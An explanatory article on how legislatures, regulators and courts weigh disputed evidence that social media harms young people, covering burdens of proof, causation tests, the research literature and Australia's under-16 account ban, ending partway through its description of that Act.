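# How legislators and courts acted on disputed evidence that social media harms young people, and what it predicts for AI chatbots

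## What has to be proved, by whom and to what standard

In recent years, lawmakers, regulators and private plaintiffs in many countries have acted against social media companies, arguing that their services damage the mental health of children and teenagers. Researchers disagree about whether the damage is real, how large it is and whom it affects. Officials and jurors have had to decide anyway, and they now face the same kind of decision about AI chatbots.

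Australia's parliament ordered the major platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In the United States, federal judges blocked state laws with similar aims, partly because they found the states' evidence of harm too weak. A Los Angeles jury found for a young woman who blamed social media companies for her mental illness. Much the same research lay behind these seemingly inconsistent decisions, but the parliament, the judges and the jurors had different questions to answer, and inconclusive evidence counted against a different party each time.

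### Burdens and standards of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed point, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof sets how much evidence is enough. In an ordinary American civil suit, the plaintiff carries the burden and the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. Under New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998), a model instruction for judges to read to jurors, the party with the burden fails on an issue if the evidence is equally balanced. Lawyers often illustrate the standard with level scales tipped by a single feather. Plaintiff Magazine's *what an expert needs to know to testify on causation* repeats that image, then describes the standard more plainly as 51 percent confidence.

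Suppose a boy claims that an app's late-night notifications caused his insomnia, and the jurors find his expert and the company's expert equally convincing. He loses, even though the company has proved nothing.

To win punitive damages, California plaintiffs must meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing" proof. *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, defines this as proof that a fact is highly probable. A jury can therefore find that a company caused an injury but not have enough evidence to award punitive damages.

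### What each forum asks

A legislature has no burden of proof. It can take precautionary action, meaning action against a possible serious harm before anyone has established its cause. Its members may read the studies, find them evenly split, and vote for a ban because they think a needless ban would do less harm than a needless delay. The ban then burdens companies and the teenagers who wanted accounts, even though the harm is still in doubt. Where a law touches no fundamental right, American courts defer to this sort of choice. The Supreme Court held in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993) that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

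Regulators in the European Union and Britain enforce duties that fall on the company. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, a very large platform must assess the "actual or foreseeable" negative effects of its service on minors and on users' well-being, and then reduce the risks it finds. Foreseeability is a low standard. If half of the competent studies link a feature to lost sleep and the other half do not, the effect is unproven but the risk is surely foreseeable, so the company has to deal with it. To impose a fine, a regulator still has to show that the company breached its duty, and it cannot do so if the evidence of a breach is evenly balanced.

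A civil jury has a narrower and harder task, since it must decide what happened to one person. The plaintiff has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the company did something wrong and that the wrong caused the injury, and loses if the evidence on either point is even. An American plaintiff usually has to get past Section 230 first, the 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted. A claim about a harmful video will therefore usually fail whatever the evidence of harm, while a claim about a design feature, such as endless scroll or autoplay, has a better chance because it concerns the company's own conduct. But a plaintiff who may sue only over design has to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the content, which is difficult because most studies measure time spent on social media as a whole.

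The burden of proof moves to the government when a law restricts speech. Judges apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, with no less restrictive means available. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the state loses. The Supreme Court wrote in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), a case about violent video games, that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech without regard to content, is easier to pass. The interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government must still show that the harms are more than conjecture, but judges give legislators some room to draw reasonable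 predictions from substantial evidence. A state might therefore win on divided scientific evidence, which would be very unlikely under strict scrutiny.

An American state can pass a law as a precaution against a harm, but if a company sues, the state may have to prove that harm.

### General and specific causation

In suits over injuries, courts divide causation in two. General causation concerns whether a product is capable of causing a type of harm in people at all. Specific causation concerns whether it caused the harm of one particular person. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the scientific manual written for American judges, illustrate general causation with smoking. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers.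 That is evidence that cigarettes can cause lung cancer. Whether they caused the cancer of one smoker who also worked with asbestos is a matter of specific causation, and Green and colleagues place it outside epidemiology altogether. (A fourth edition of the manual came out in 2025. According to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a defense lawyer's commentary, much of the epidemiology chapter carries over.)

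The second step is sometimes easy. Asbestosis does not occur without asbestos, so the diagnosis identifies the cause, and nobody needs a study to connect a fall from a bicycle with a broken arm. The step is very hard for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which have many causes and were common long before smartphones.

Studies of general causation can be misleading because of confounding, in which a third factor produces both the exposure and the disease. Green and colleagues give an invented study of alcohol and emphysema in which drinkers get emphysema at about twice the rate of nondrinkers, 6.9 percent against 3.4 percent. The difference almost disappears when the sample is split by smoking. The rate is 8.1 percent among smokers whether or not they drink, and about 2 percent among nonsmokers in both groups. Drinkers had more emphysema because they were more likely to smoke. A critic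 of the social media research can likewise argue that some teenagers were already unhappy and went online for that reason.

When an association seems to survive such checks, researchers often turn to nine considerations that Hill published in 1965. The only indispensable one is that the exposure came first (temporality). An association is also more likely to be causal if it is strong, if it recurs across different studies and settings (consistency), if the exposure goes with one particular disease (specificity), and if more exposure goes with more disease (dose-response). It also helps if a known mechanism could explain the link (plausibility), if causation fits what else is known about the disease (coherence), if changing the exposure changes the outcome (experiment), and if similar exposures have similar effects (analogy).

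Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, point out that Hill called these "viewpoints" and did not want anyone to use them as a checklist. Their reassessment keeps most of the list but gives less weight to dose-response, because confounding can easily produce it. If unhappiness leads teenagers to use their phones more, the unhappiest will presumably use them the most, and the data will show a gradient that the phones did not cause.

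### But-for cause and substantial factor

Under the traditional but-for test, conduct legally caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian who would otherwise have crossed safely, running the light is a but-for cause of the injury. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two separate fires reach a house together and burn it down. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither is a but-for cause, and under this test both people who set them would escape liability.

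California instead uses the substantial-factor test. The state's supreme court chose it in Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991), a suit by the parents of a 12-year-old boy who drowned in a lake. The jury found the defendants negligent but found that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The jurors had heard an older instruction that contained a but-for test, and the supreme court disapproved that instruction as confusing. The current instruction is the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation*. In Plaintiff Magazine's paraphrase, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

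The substantial-factor test can include the but-for test, because California judges can add a sentence telling jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In practice, the tests differ mainly when harm has several causes. Suppose classmates bullied a girl, her parents were divorcing and she spent six hours a day on an app. Under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), written for negligence claims, a company whose negligence was a substantial factor in her harm cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

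The logic behind that instruction is sound. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) describes a man with lung cancer who smoked for 20 years and lived beside a busy, polluted road. Asking whether smoking was *a* cause of his cancer makes sense, but asking whether it was *the* cause is misleading, because both smoking and pollution may have been necessary. The probabilities that each was a cause can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. Likewise, a defense lawyer who shows that bullying probably contributed to a girl's depression has not shown that the app played no part.

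### From a population to one person

Studies describe groups, and a jury has to decide about an individual. A simple formula connects the two:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk, the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 teenagers who use a service lightly become depressed in a given year, against 30 of every 1,000 otherwise similar teenagers who use it heavily. The relative risk is 1.5. Of the 30 cases among heavy users, 20 would be expected anyway and 10 are extra, so the chance that a case picked at random is an extra one is 10 in 30, or 33 percent. If 40 of every 1,000 heavy users became depressed, the relative risk would be 2 and the chance would be 20 in 40, or 50 percent.

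This is why some courts treat a doubled risk as a threshold. A relative risk of exactly 2 gives a tie, which the plaintiff loses, and anything above it makes causation more likely than not. Green and colleagues report that some courts hold that a relative risk above 2 is enough to let a jury decide specific causation, while others require it. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists, among others, a 2001 ruling in a suit against Baxter Healthcare in which a federal judge in New York wrote that epidemiological evidence must show a relative risk above 2 to be sufficient. A year later, in a ruling that Green and colleagues quote, a federal judge in New Jersey declined to treat 2.0 as a "password" and weighed it together with the rest of the evidence. Small relative risks are also suspect because modest bias or confounding can produce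 them where no effect exists.

The formula is exact only if the exposure never protects anyone. In the example, 20 in 1,000 light users became depressed, so 20 in 1,000 similar teenagers would have become depressed without heavy use. If heavy use protects nobody, those 20 are among the 30 cases observed in heavy users, and the service caused the other 10. But if heavy use keeps 10 of the 20 well, perhaps because isolated teenagers find friends online, only 10 of the 30 cases would have happened anyway, and the service caused the other 20. The relative risk is still 1.5, but the probability of causation rises from 33 to 67 percent. If heavy use protects all 20, the service caused all 30 cases.

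Dawid and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a hypothetical trial in which 30 percent of patients recover from a headache with aspirin and 12 percent without it. Given these data, the probability that aspirin caused the recovery of a patient who took it could be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. A bigger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without aspirin on the same occasion. For the same reason, nobody can confirm from such data that an exposure never protects anyone.

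Tian and Pearl (2013) state in *Probabilities of Causation* that the formula equals the probability of causation if there is no confounding and the exposure protects no one from the harm. If the exposure does protect some people, the formula gives a lower bound, so a court that insists on a doubled risk is applying a stricter test than "more probable than not". If there is confounding, the formula may not give even a lower bound. For example, if unhappy teenagers drift into heavy use, the measured relative risk is too high and the formula overstates what the service did. The formula can also understate causation. Courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have come later, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes, and the formula can miss people who would eventually have fallen ill anyway.

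A true relative risk of 1.5 is compatible with a probability of anywhere from 33 to 100 percent that the exposure caused a plaintiff's harm. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against inferring that a relative risk below 2 puts this probability under one half and so defeats the claim. The warning is mathematically correct, but it does not help a plaintiff who has no other evidence, because the plaintiff carries the burden of proof and a range that straddles 50 percent does not meet it. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with any judge who has to rule when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

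Plaintiffs can add evidence about themselves, which matters because an average risk can hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote epidemiologists who observe that a relative risk of 1.5 may consist of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. By the formula, a case in the first group has an 80 percent chance of being due to the exposure, and a case in the second about 9 percent. A plaintiff's case then depends heavily on whether she can show that she belongs to the vulnerable tenth.

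Ruling out rival causes works in a similar way. Suppose genes account for half of the 20 background cases in the example above, and tests show that a particular plaintiff does not carry them. She is then one of 20 remaining cases, 10 of them extra, so the probability that the exposure caused her condition rises from 33 to 50 percent at the same relative risk of 1.5. Lawyers call this method differential etiology: an expert lists the known causes of a condition and eliminates those that do not fit the patient. It presupposes general causation, since the remaining cause must be capable of producing the condition, and it works poorly for conditions whose causes are largely unknown.

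For social media, the formula is often more useful as a way of thinking than as a calculation, because many studies report correlations or differences in average well-being measured in standard deviations. Converting those results into a relative risk requires assuming a point at which low mood becomes illness.

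## The research on social media and young people's mental health

Depression among young Americans rose steeply as social media spread. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, cite survey data showing that the number of people aged 18 to 23 with a recent major depressive episode grew by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. The timing suggested that social media might be a cause, but many other things changed that decade too. Researchers have since compared heavy users with light ones, compared places that got a platform early with those that got it late, and paid people to log off.

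These studies usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that puts different questionnaires on one scale. An improvement of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Surveys of teenagers

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, did much to start the argument. In 2017 she and three colleagues reported that, in two large surveys of American school pupils, teenagers who spent more time on screens had more depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts.

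Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists then at Oxford, replied in 2019. They reanalyzed the same surveys and added a British one, for a total of 355,358 adolescents. They worried that surveys with dozens of questions let a researcher pick, even unintentionally, the combination that produces a striking result. Their remedy was specification-curve analysis, which Orben explains in *Improving Transparency*, the thesis version of the paper. The researcher lists every defensible way of measuring well-being, measuring technology use and adjusting for other factors, then runs the analysis each way and reports all the results. The British survey alone allowed about 604 million combinations, of which Orben ran 20,004.

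The associations between technology use and well-being were mostly negative and very small. The median coefficients were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. A coefficient of −0.035 means that a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average scores, on average, 0.035 standard deviations lower in well-being. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a figure the University of Oxford put in the headline of its press release, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019). Orben judged effects of that size probably too small to justify a policy change.

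"Technology" here included television and even owning a computer. In the American survey that asked about social media separately, the median was −0.031 for social media and −0.005 for all technology. In the British survey, the median for social media was −0.056. Twenge objects that the link is small only when parents rate their children's mental health, and much bigger when teenagers rate their own. Orben's figures contain the same gap, with a British median of −0.046 from the adolescents' answers and about zero from their caregivers'. Twenge also quotes researchers who argue that 1.88 times the odds of suicidal thoughts is definitely relevant in practice.

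Adjusting for other factors matters at least as much. The British median was −0.068 without adjustment and −0.005 with it. The adjustments covered household income and the mother's psychological distress, which are plausible confounders, but also the teenager's closeness to parents and attitude to school. If heavy use damages that closeness or attitude, adjusting for them hides part of the harm. The survey cannot show whether it does, because it measured everything at about the same time.

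Reviews of this literature also conflict. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) lists several meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) that put the correlation between time on social media and depression at 0.11 to 0.17, or 1 to 3 percent of the variation in depression. The correlation rises to 0.32 for "problematic" use, which resembles addiction, probably in part because questionnaires about problematic use ask about distress. *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated* (Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues) pooled 46 studies of young people and found no evidence that time on social media is correlated with mental health problems.

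Studies that follow the same teenagers over time give some idea of whether social media use or poor mental health came first. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a study in the journal *Pediatrics* of more than 11,000 American adolescents over five years. Compulsive use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, while anxiety showed no such cycle. The depression result can be cited both by those who argue that social media harms teenagers and by those who argue that depressed teenagers use it more.

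Two other large studies of adolescents came out in January 2026. In one, of about 100,000 Australian pupils, moderate users had the best well-being. In the other, which followed about 25,000 pupils in and around Manchester, researchers found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents both as proof that the "panic" does not hold up. That is fair for the Manchester study but too strong for the Australian one, in which the heaviest users had worse well-being than moderate users.

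The strength of the association depends on what a survey asks. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, a smaller study from 2026, surveyed 365 adolescents with an average age of 12.8. Whether they had ever used social media explained 3.4 percent of the variation in anxiety and 1.4 percent in depression. The age at which they first used it explained more, 5.1 percent for anxiety and 3.2 percent for depression. These figures are several times Orben's 0.4 percent, but they are still correlations.

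### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges one group at a time until September 2006, when it opened to the general public. Braghieri and colleagues treated this rollout as a natural experiment. They collected the dates on which 775 colleges got access, many of them from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched those dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health.

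Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook and subtracts the change over the same period at colleges whose access had stayed the same. This removes permanent differences between colleges and anything that affected all students at once. The remainder is Facebook's effect, provided that mental health would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both sets of colleges. This is open to some doubt, because Facebook went first to more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. The team looked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived and repeated the analysis with several alternative estimators.

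An index of poor mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The researchers equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook would account for about 24 percent of the growth in severe depression among college students over two decades. The effect was larger for students predicted to be prone to mental illness based on age, sex and similar traits. In that group, diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use all rose.

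Facebook most likely harmed students' mental health by leading them to compare themselves unfavorably with others. The harm was greater for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and students changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank after Facebook arrived.

This study is probably the best single piece of causal evidence on young people, but it covers college students and a version of Facebook that hardly resembles today's services. The survey never asked who had an account, so the estimate is the average effect on students at colleges with Facebook, whether or not they used it. About 85 percent of students at those colleges had a profile by September 2005.

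### Paying people to log off

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and two colleagues published the first large deactivation trial in 2020. They paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and the group's well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to users who stayed.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment that a larger team ran before the 2020 presidential election. The team worked with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults, and offered a random 27 percent of each sample $150 to stay off for six weeks. Everyone else got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the trial measured the effect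 of five extra weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved users' scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. For comparison, they cite a review in which psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average.

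Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. People who argue that social media is harmful cite this result because it is the closest match to the public worry about girls. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it included nobody under 18. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, produced larger gains for people over 35.

The trial also casts some doubt on the surveys. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to data from their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

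Four experiments from 2026 found no benefit from limiting social media use. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports that Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University told young adults to cap their use at 30 or 60 minutes a day. The experiments had more than 870 participants in total, and the researchers registered their plans beforehand. They were checking a well-known 2018 experiment in which Melissa Hunt and colleagues limited students to 10 minutes a day on each of three platforms and reported less loneliness, and less depression among those who had started out most depressed.

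Most of the Carleton participants ignored the cap. In the first three experiments, participants averaged nearly three hours a day at the start, and weekly screenshots from their phones showed that those with a limit cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes. Because use fell so little, the null result is much better evidence on whether telling people to cut down helps than on whether three hours a day does harm.

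Distressed users may respond differently. In *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out*, Davis and Goldfield (2025) report a randomized trial of 220 young people with emotional distress. Those who limited their use improved on all three measures in the title. Studies without random assignment point the same way but are weaker evidence. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) summarizes a study of 2,358 heavy users aged 18 to 24 who each had depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. Two years later, 57 percent of those who had cut back no longer reported all four problems, compared with 49 percent of those who had not. Some may have cut back because they were already getting better. Participants in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, a 2025 study of 373 young adults, chose whether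 to take a week off, so self-selection may have affected its results too.

Few of these experiments have enrolled minors, and those that did have tended to test something broader than social media use, such as a family's two-week break from all leisure screens. British researchers have begun to run experiments on teenagers' social media use specifically. One project, registered with ISRCTN as *NOMO app and teenage social media use*, compares secondary schools that use an app to reduce pupils' social media time with schools that do not.

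### Adding up the experiments

In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of slightly under 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. He concluded that "mean effect sizes are no different from zero", and that this undermined the causal claims of Twenge and of Jonathan Haidt, the New York University psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* calls his review's design invalid and its data erroneous.

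Haidt and a research colleague, Zach Rausch, criticized the paper in their newsletter, After Babel. In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, they reanalyzed the experiments and found benefits from reducing social media use. Their first attempt was also flawed because it used a simple average, which gave a tiny study as much weight as a large one. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, criticized their statistics and, to a lesser extent, Ferguson's. In a later post, After Babel alleged that the paper had wrong effect sizes, wrong sample sizes and faulty choices about which studies to include, and argued that its result was insignificant only because of these errors.

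The most useful criticism came from Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, who sorted Ferguson's studies by length in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. Breaks from social media shorter than a week tended to make people feel worse, and breaks of a week or more tended to make them feel better, so the average effect across both groups was near zero. This may be because people who give up a habit feel worse for the first few days. But researchers don't assign study length at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

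Later meta-analyses have mostly found a small benefit from using social media less. May and colleagues combined 10 randomized trials with 1,491 participants, whose average age was 24, and estimated that cutting back reduces depressive symptoms by 0.25 SD. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 trials and found a modest gain in well-being, though estimates varied by outcome. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, is the largest so far, covering 35 experiments and 7,160 people, mostly of college age. It estimates reductions of 0.22 SD in depression and 0.19 SD in anxiety. Longer interventions again reduced depression more.

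In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, Ferguson (2026) maintains his earlier position and counts three meta-analyses that found "null" or "weak" effects. The higher figures do warrant caution. Participants know whether they have given up Instagram, can often guess what the researchers hope to see, and rate their own mood afterward. The preprint also covers only 7,160 people, so it cannot include the 2020 election trial, in which more than 31,000 participants completed the final survey and the effects were about a quarter the size. It is a familiar and slightly worrying pattern when small trials find large effects and a very large trial finds small ones. Still, the election trial gave its control group a week off too, and it took place during an election.

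### What the two sides disagree about

Haidt, Rausch and Twenge argue that several kinds of evidence, each imperfect, together show that social media harms young people. Orben, Przybylski, Ferguson and Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argue that the effects are small, mixed or confounded. Odgers especially stresses reverse causation, the possibility that young people who are already struggling use social media more, or use it differently. The two groups disagree partly over the numbers, and much of the remaining disagreement comes from using the same studies to answer different questions.

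Nearly all the experiments enrolled adults, but the dispute is about 11- to 17-year-olds. Critics of the "harm" reading correctly say that results from 24-year-olds prove nothing about 13-year-olds. For the same reason, null results in adults don't show that social media is safe for teenagers. Haidt's side expects larger effects at younger ages, and the higher figure for young women on Instagram is consistent with that. Nobody has tested this in a large trial on teenagers.

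A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people with extreme and impairing use, but not for the vast majority. That minority is hard to identify. One research group has tried to estimate the share of teenagers whom social media harms, helps or does not affect, but *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski, 2025) argues that the published proportions are unreliable. Most studies also draw on the general population, and few on adolescents with clinically significant symptoms, according to The Mental Elf's summary of a 2024 review by Fassi and colleagues.

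A girl who quits Instagram by herself may lose touch with friends who still use it. An experiment that removes one person at a time could therefore miss a harm, or even find a benefit from staying, when the whole class would be better off without the app. Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect on a whole college, which is one reason Haidt's side values their study. But a group-wide effect is of little use to a plaintiff, who has to show what the product did to her when her friends already had it.

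Researchers know least about the effects of design. Most studies measure time spent or remove an entire app, so they can't isolate the effects of autoplay or endless scroll. The college study doesn't help much either, because Facebook did not yet have a news feed in 2004 and 2005. The best clue comes from Allcott and colleagues, who tracked phone use and found that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. Any benefit they felt must therefore have come from leaving Instagram itself rather than from less screen time. The cause might be Instagram's design or the pictures other users posted, and Section 230 makes many lawsuits depend on that distinction.

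### Two official readings of 2023

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, concluded in an advisory on social media and youth mental health that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children and adolescents. The research he cited included a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. Some courts look for a relative risk of that size, but the study was observational, and adjusting for participants' earlier mental health does not remove every confounder.

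In December the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, published a committee's report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. The committee found that the research it had reviewed did not justify concluding that social media alters the health of adolescents as a whole.

These findings can both be true, because evidence too weak to prove harm may also be too weak to prove safety. Murthy compared social media with toys, cars and medicines, for which the United States has often put protections in place until a product is shown to be safe. Under that approach, doubt about safety is a reason to restrict the company. The committee asked whether the literature supported a causal claim, so it treated doubt as a reason not to accept the claim.

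The burden of proof explains only part of the difference. The committee was also more skeptical of the studies and gave more attention to the benefits of social media, such as support for isolated teenagers. It still recommended industry standards for platform design. Its conclusion was about the population as a whole and does not rule out serious harm to a minority.

### From a small shift to one plaintiff

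A small average effect can mean a low probability that a service caused an individual plaintiff's illness. Suppose symptom scores among a service's light users follow a bell curve, and the worst 5 percent count as ill. The cut-off is then 1.645 SD above the average. If heavy use raises everyone's score by 0.1 SD, the cut-off is only 1.545 SD above the heavy users' average, and about 6.1 percent of them exceed it. The relative risk (RR) is 6.1 divided by 5, or about 1.22, so the probability of causation, (RR − 1) / RR, is about 18 percent.

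The same shift looks trivial when researchers express it as the share of variation it explains. If half the population uses the service heavily and half lightly, a gap of 0.1 SD accounts for about 0.25 percent of the variation in scores, less than Orben's 0.4 percent. Yet the same gap means 22 percent more illness among heavy users, which is a lot of teenagers in a large country. This is one reason the two sides describe similar numbers so differently.

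For an individual plaintiff, a probability of 18 percent is far short of "more likely than not". Reaching even 50 percent would require doubling the share above the cut-off, which would take a shift of about 0.36 SD. Even if using social media did as much harm as quitting did good in the 2026 preprint, the full 0.22 SD, the probability would be about 35 percent. In the college study, the rise from 25 to 27 percent is a relative risk of 1.08, which gives a probability of about 7 percent.

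These calculations assume that the shift is entirely causal, that it is the same for everyone, and that scores follow a bell curve even in the far tail, where real depression scores often do not. They also assume that a cutoff score on a questionnaire can stand for an illness.

The assumption of an equal shift matters most. If the service raised the scores of 100 vulnerable users out of 1,000 heavy users by 1 SD and did not affect the other 900, the average shift would still be 0.1 SD. About 26 of the 100 vulnerable users would exceed the cut-off, compared with 5 without the service, so the probability that the service caused any given case among them would be about 81 percent. Of the other 900, 45 would exceed the cut-off, none because of the service. Across all 1,000 users, the service would have caused 21 of 71 cases, or 30 percent.

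A plaintiff who can prove that she is one of the vulnerable 100 therefore has a strong case, even though the average effect is the same as when the probability was 18 percent. But vulnerable teenagers are often already unhappy. If 20 percent of them would have passed the cut-off without the service, the same shift puts 56 percent past it, and the probability that the service was the cause falls from 81 to 64 percent.

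## Age limits in Australia and Britain

Australia's parliament chose to set an age limit for social media in 2024, and the British government followed in 2026, while researchers were still arguing over the evidence. A plaintiff who blames social media for her depression has to prove that it harmed her, but a legislature can act without proof about any individual. If legislators believe that a service badly harms one teenager in ten, and nobody can tell in advance which one, they can keep all ten off it.

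### How Australia got its law

The Australian law began in South Australia. In May 2024 the state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia's High Court, how the state could bar children from social media. Malinauskas has said that his wife read Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. French's job was to design a workable law, not to settle the science. He reported in September with a draft bill that would exclude children under 14 and require parental consent at 14 and 15.

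Days later, on 10 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that he would legislate for a minimum age as a "handbrake on harms", according to the Australian Government's fact sheet *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*. He later settled on 16, whereas French had proposed letting children join at 14 with a parent's consent.

In October more than 140 academics signed an open letter that called a ban "too blunt an instrument". They argued that it would do nothing for children who got onto the platforms anyway, give companies less reason to build protections for children, and cut young people off from information and friends. They wanted safety standards for the platforms instead. The University of Melbourne's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* points out that the signatories did not deny that social media does harm. Better evidence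 of harm would not have answered their objections, which were to the ban itself.

A joint parliamentary committee had meanwhile spent months studying social media's effects. It reported in November without backing an age limit, and the trade paper AdNews ran the story under the headline *Parliamentary inquiry finds social media age ban is not the answer*. Some supporters of a limit made only modest claims for it. In the speech *Social Media and Australian Society Joint Select Committee final report*, the Labor MP Claydon concedes that an age limit might not be perfect and should not be the only measure, but says it would give "important breathing space" for longer-term reform. Claydon also describes parents who told the committee that social media had contributed to eating disorders and suicides.

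The Australian government introduced its bill on 21 November 2024, and a Senate committee took it up the same day. The inquiry lasted until 26 November, with one hearing and 107 published submissions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the committee's report. The House began debating the bill on 25 November, before the committee reported, and passed it on 27 November. The Senate passed an amended version by 34 votes to 19 the next day, and the bill cleared parliament on 29 November, eight days after it was introduced. The main opposition party largely supported it.

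The evidence that reached parliament in those eight days was uneven. In the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024), the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, cited a survey in which almost two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen extremely harmful material online, such as content about suicide, self-harm or drug abuse. The figure is worrying, but it measures exposure, not injury. It also offers an odd justification for the bill, since about half of that age group is over the limit and the bill does not remove harmful content.

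*Views on the bill*, the Australian parliamentary committee's chapter on the testimony, records a stronger claim by Danielle Einstein, a clinical psychologist, who told senators that depression and anxiety "invariably" improve when people restrict social media, and that the downsides massively outweigh any benefits. The experiments do not support "invariably", since the average benefit is small and some experiments found none. The committee held one hearing and had little time to test any witness's claims, whereas in court the other side could have cross-examined Einstein.

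David Pocock, an independent senator, called in *Additional Comments from Senator David Pocock* for researchers to get access to the platforms' data so that they could assess the effects. The Australian Government (2026) did not publish its formal response to the committee's November 2024 report until 18 June 2026, six months after the ban had begun.

### What the Act requires

The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires providers of "age-restricted social media platforms" to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The duty falls only on the companies, not on parents or young people, and neither a child who gets an account nor a parent who helps commits an offense, as the Australian Government's *Albanese Government delivers world-leading legislation to protect children online* (2024) stated when the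 bill was introduced.

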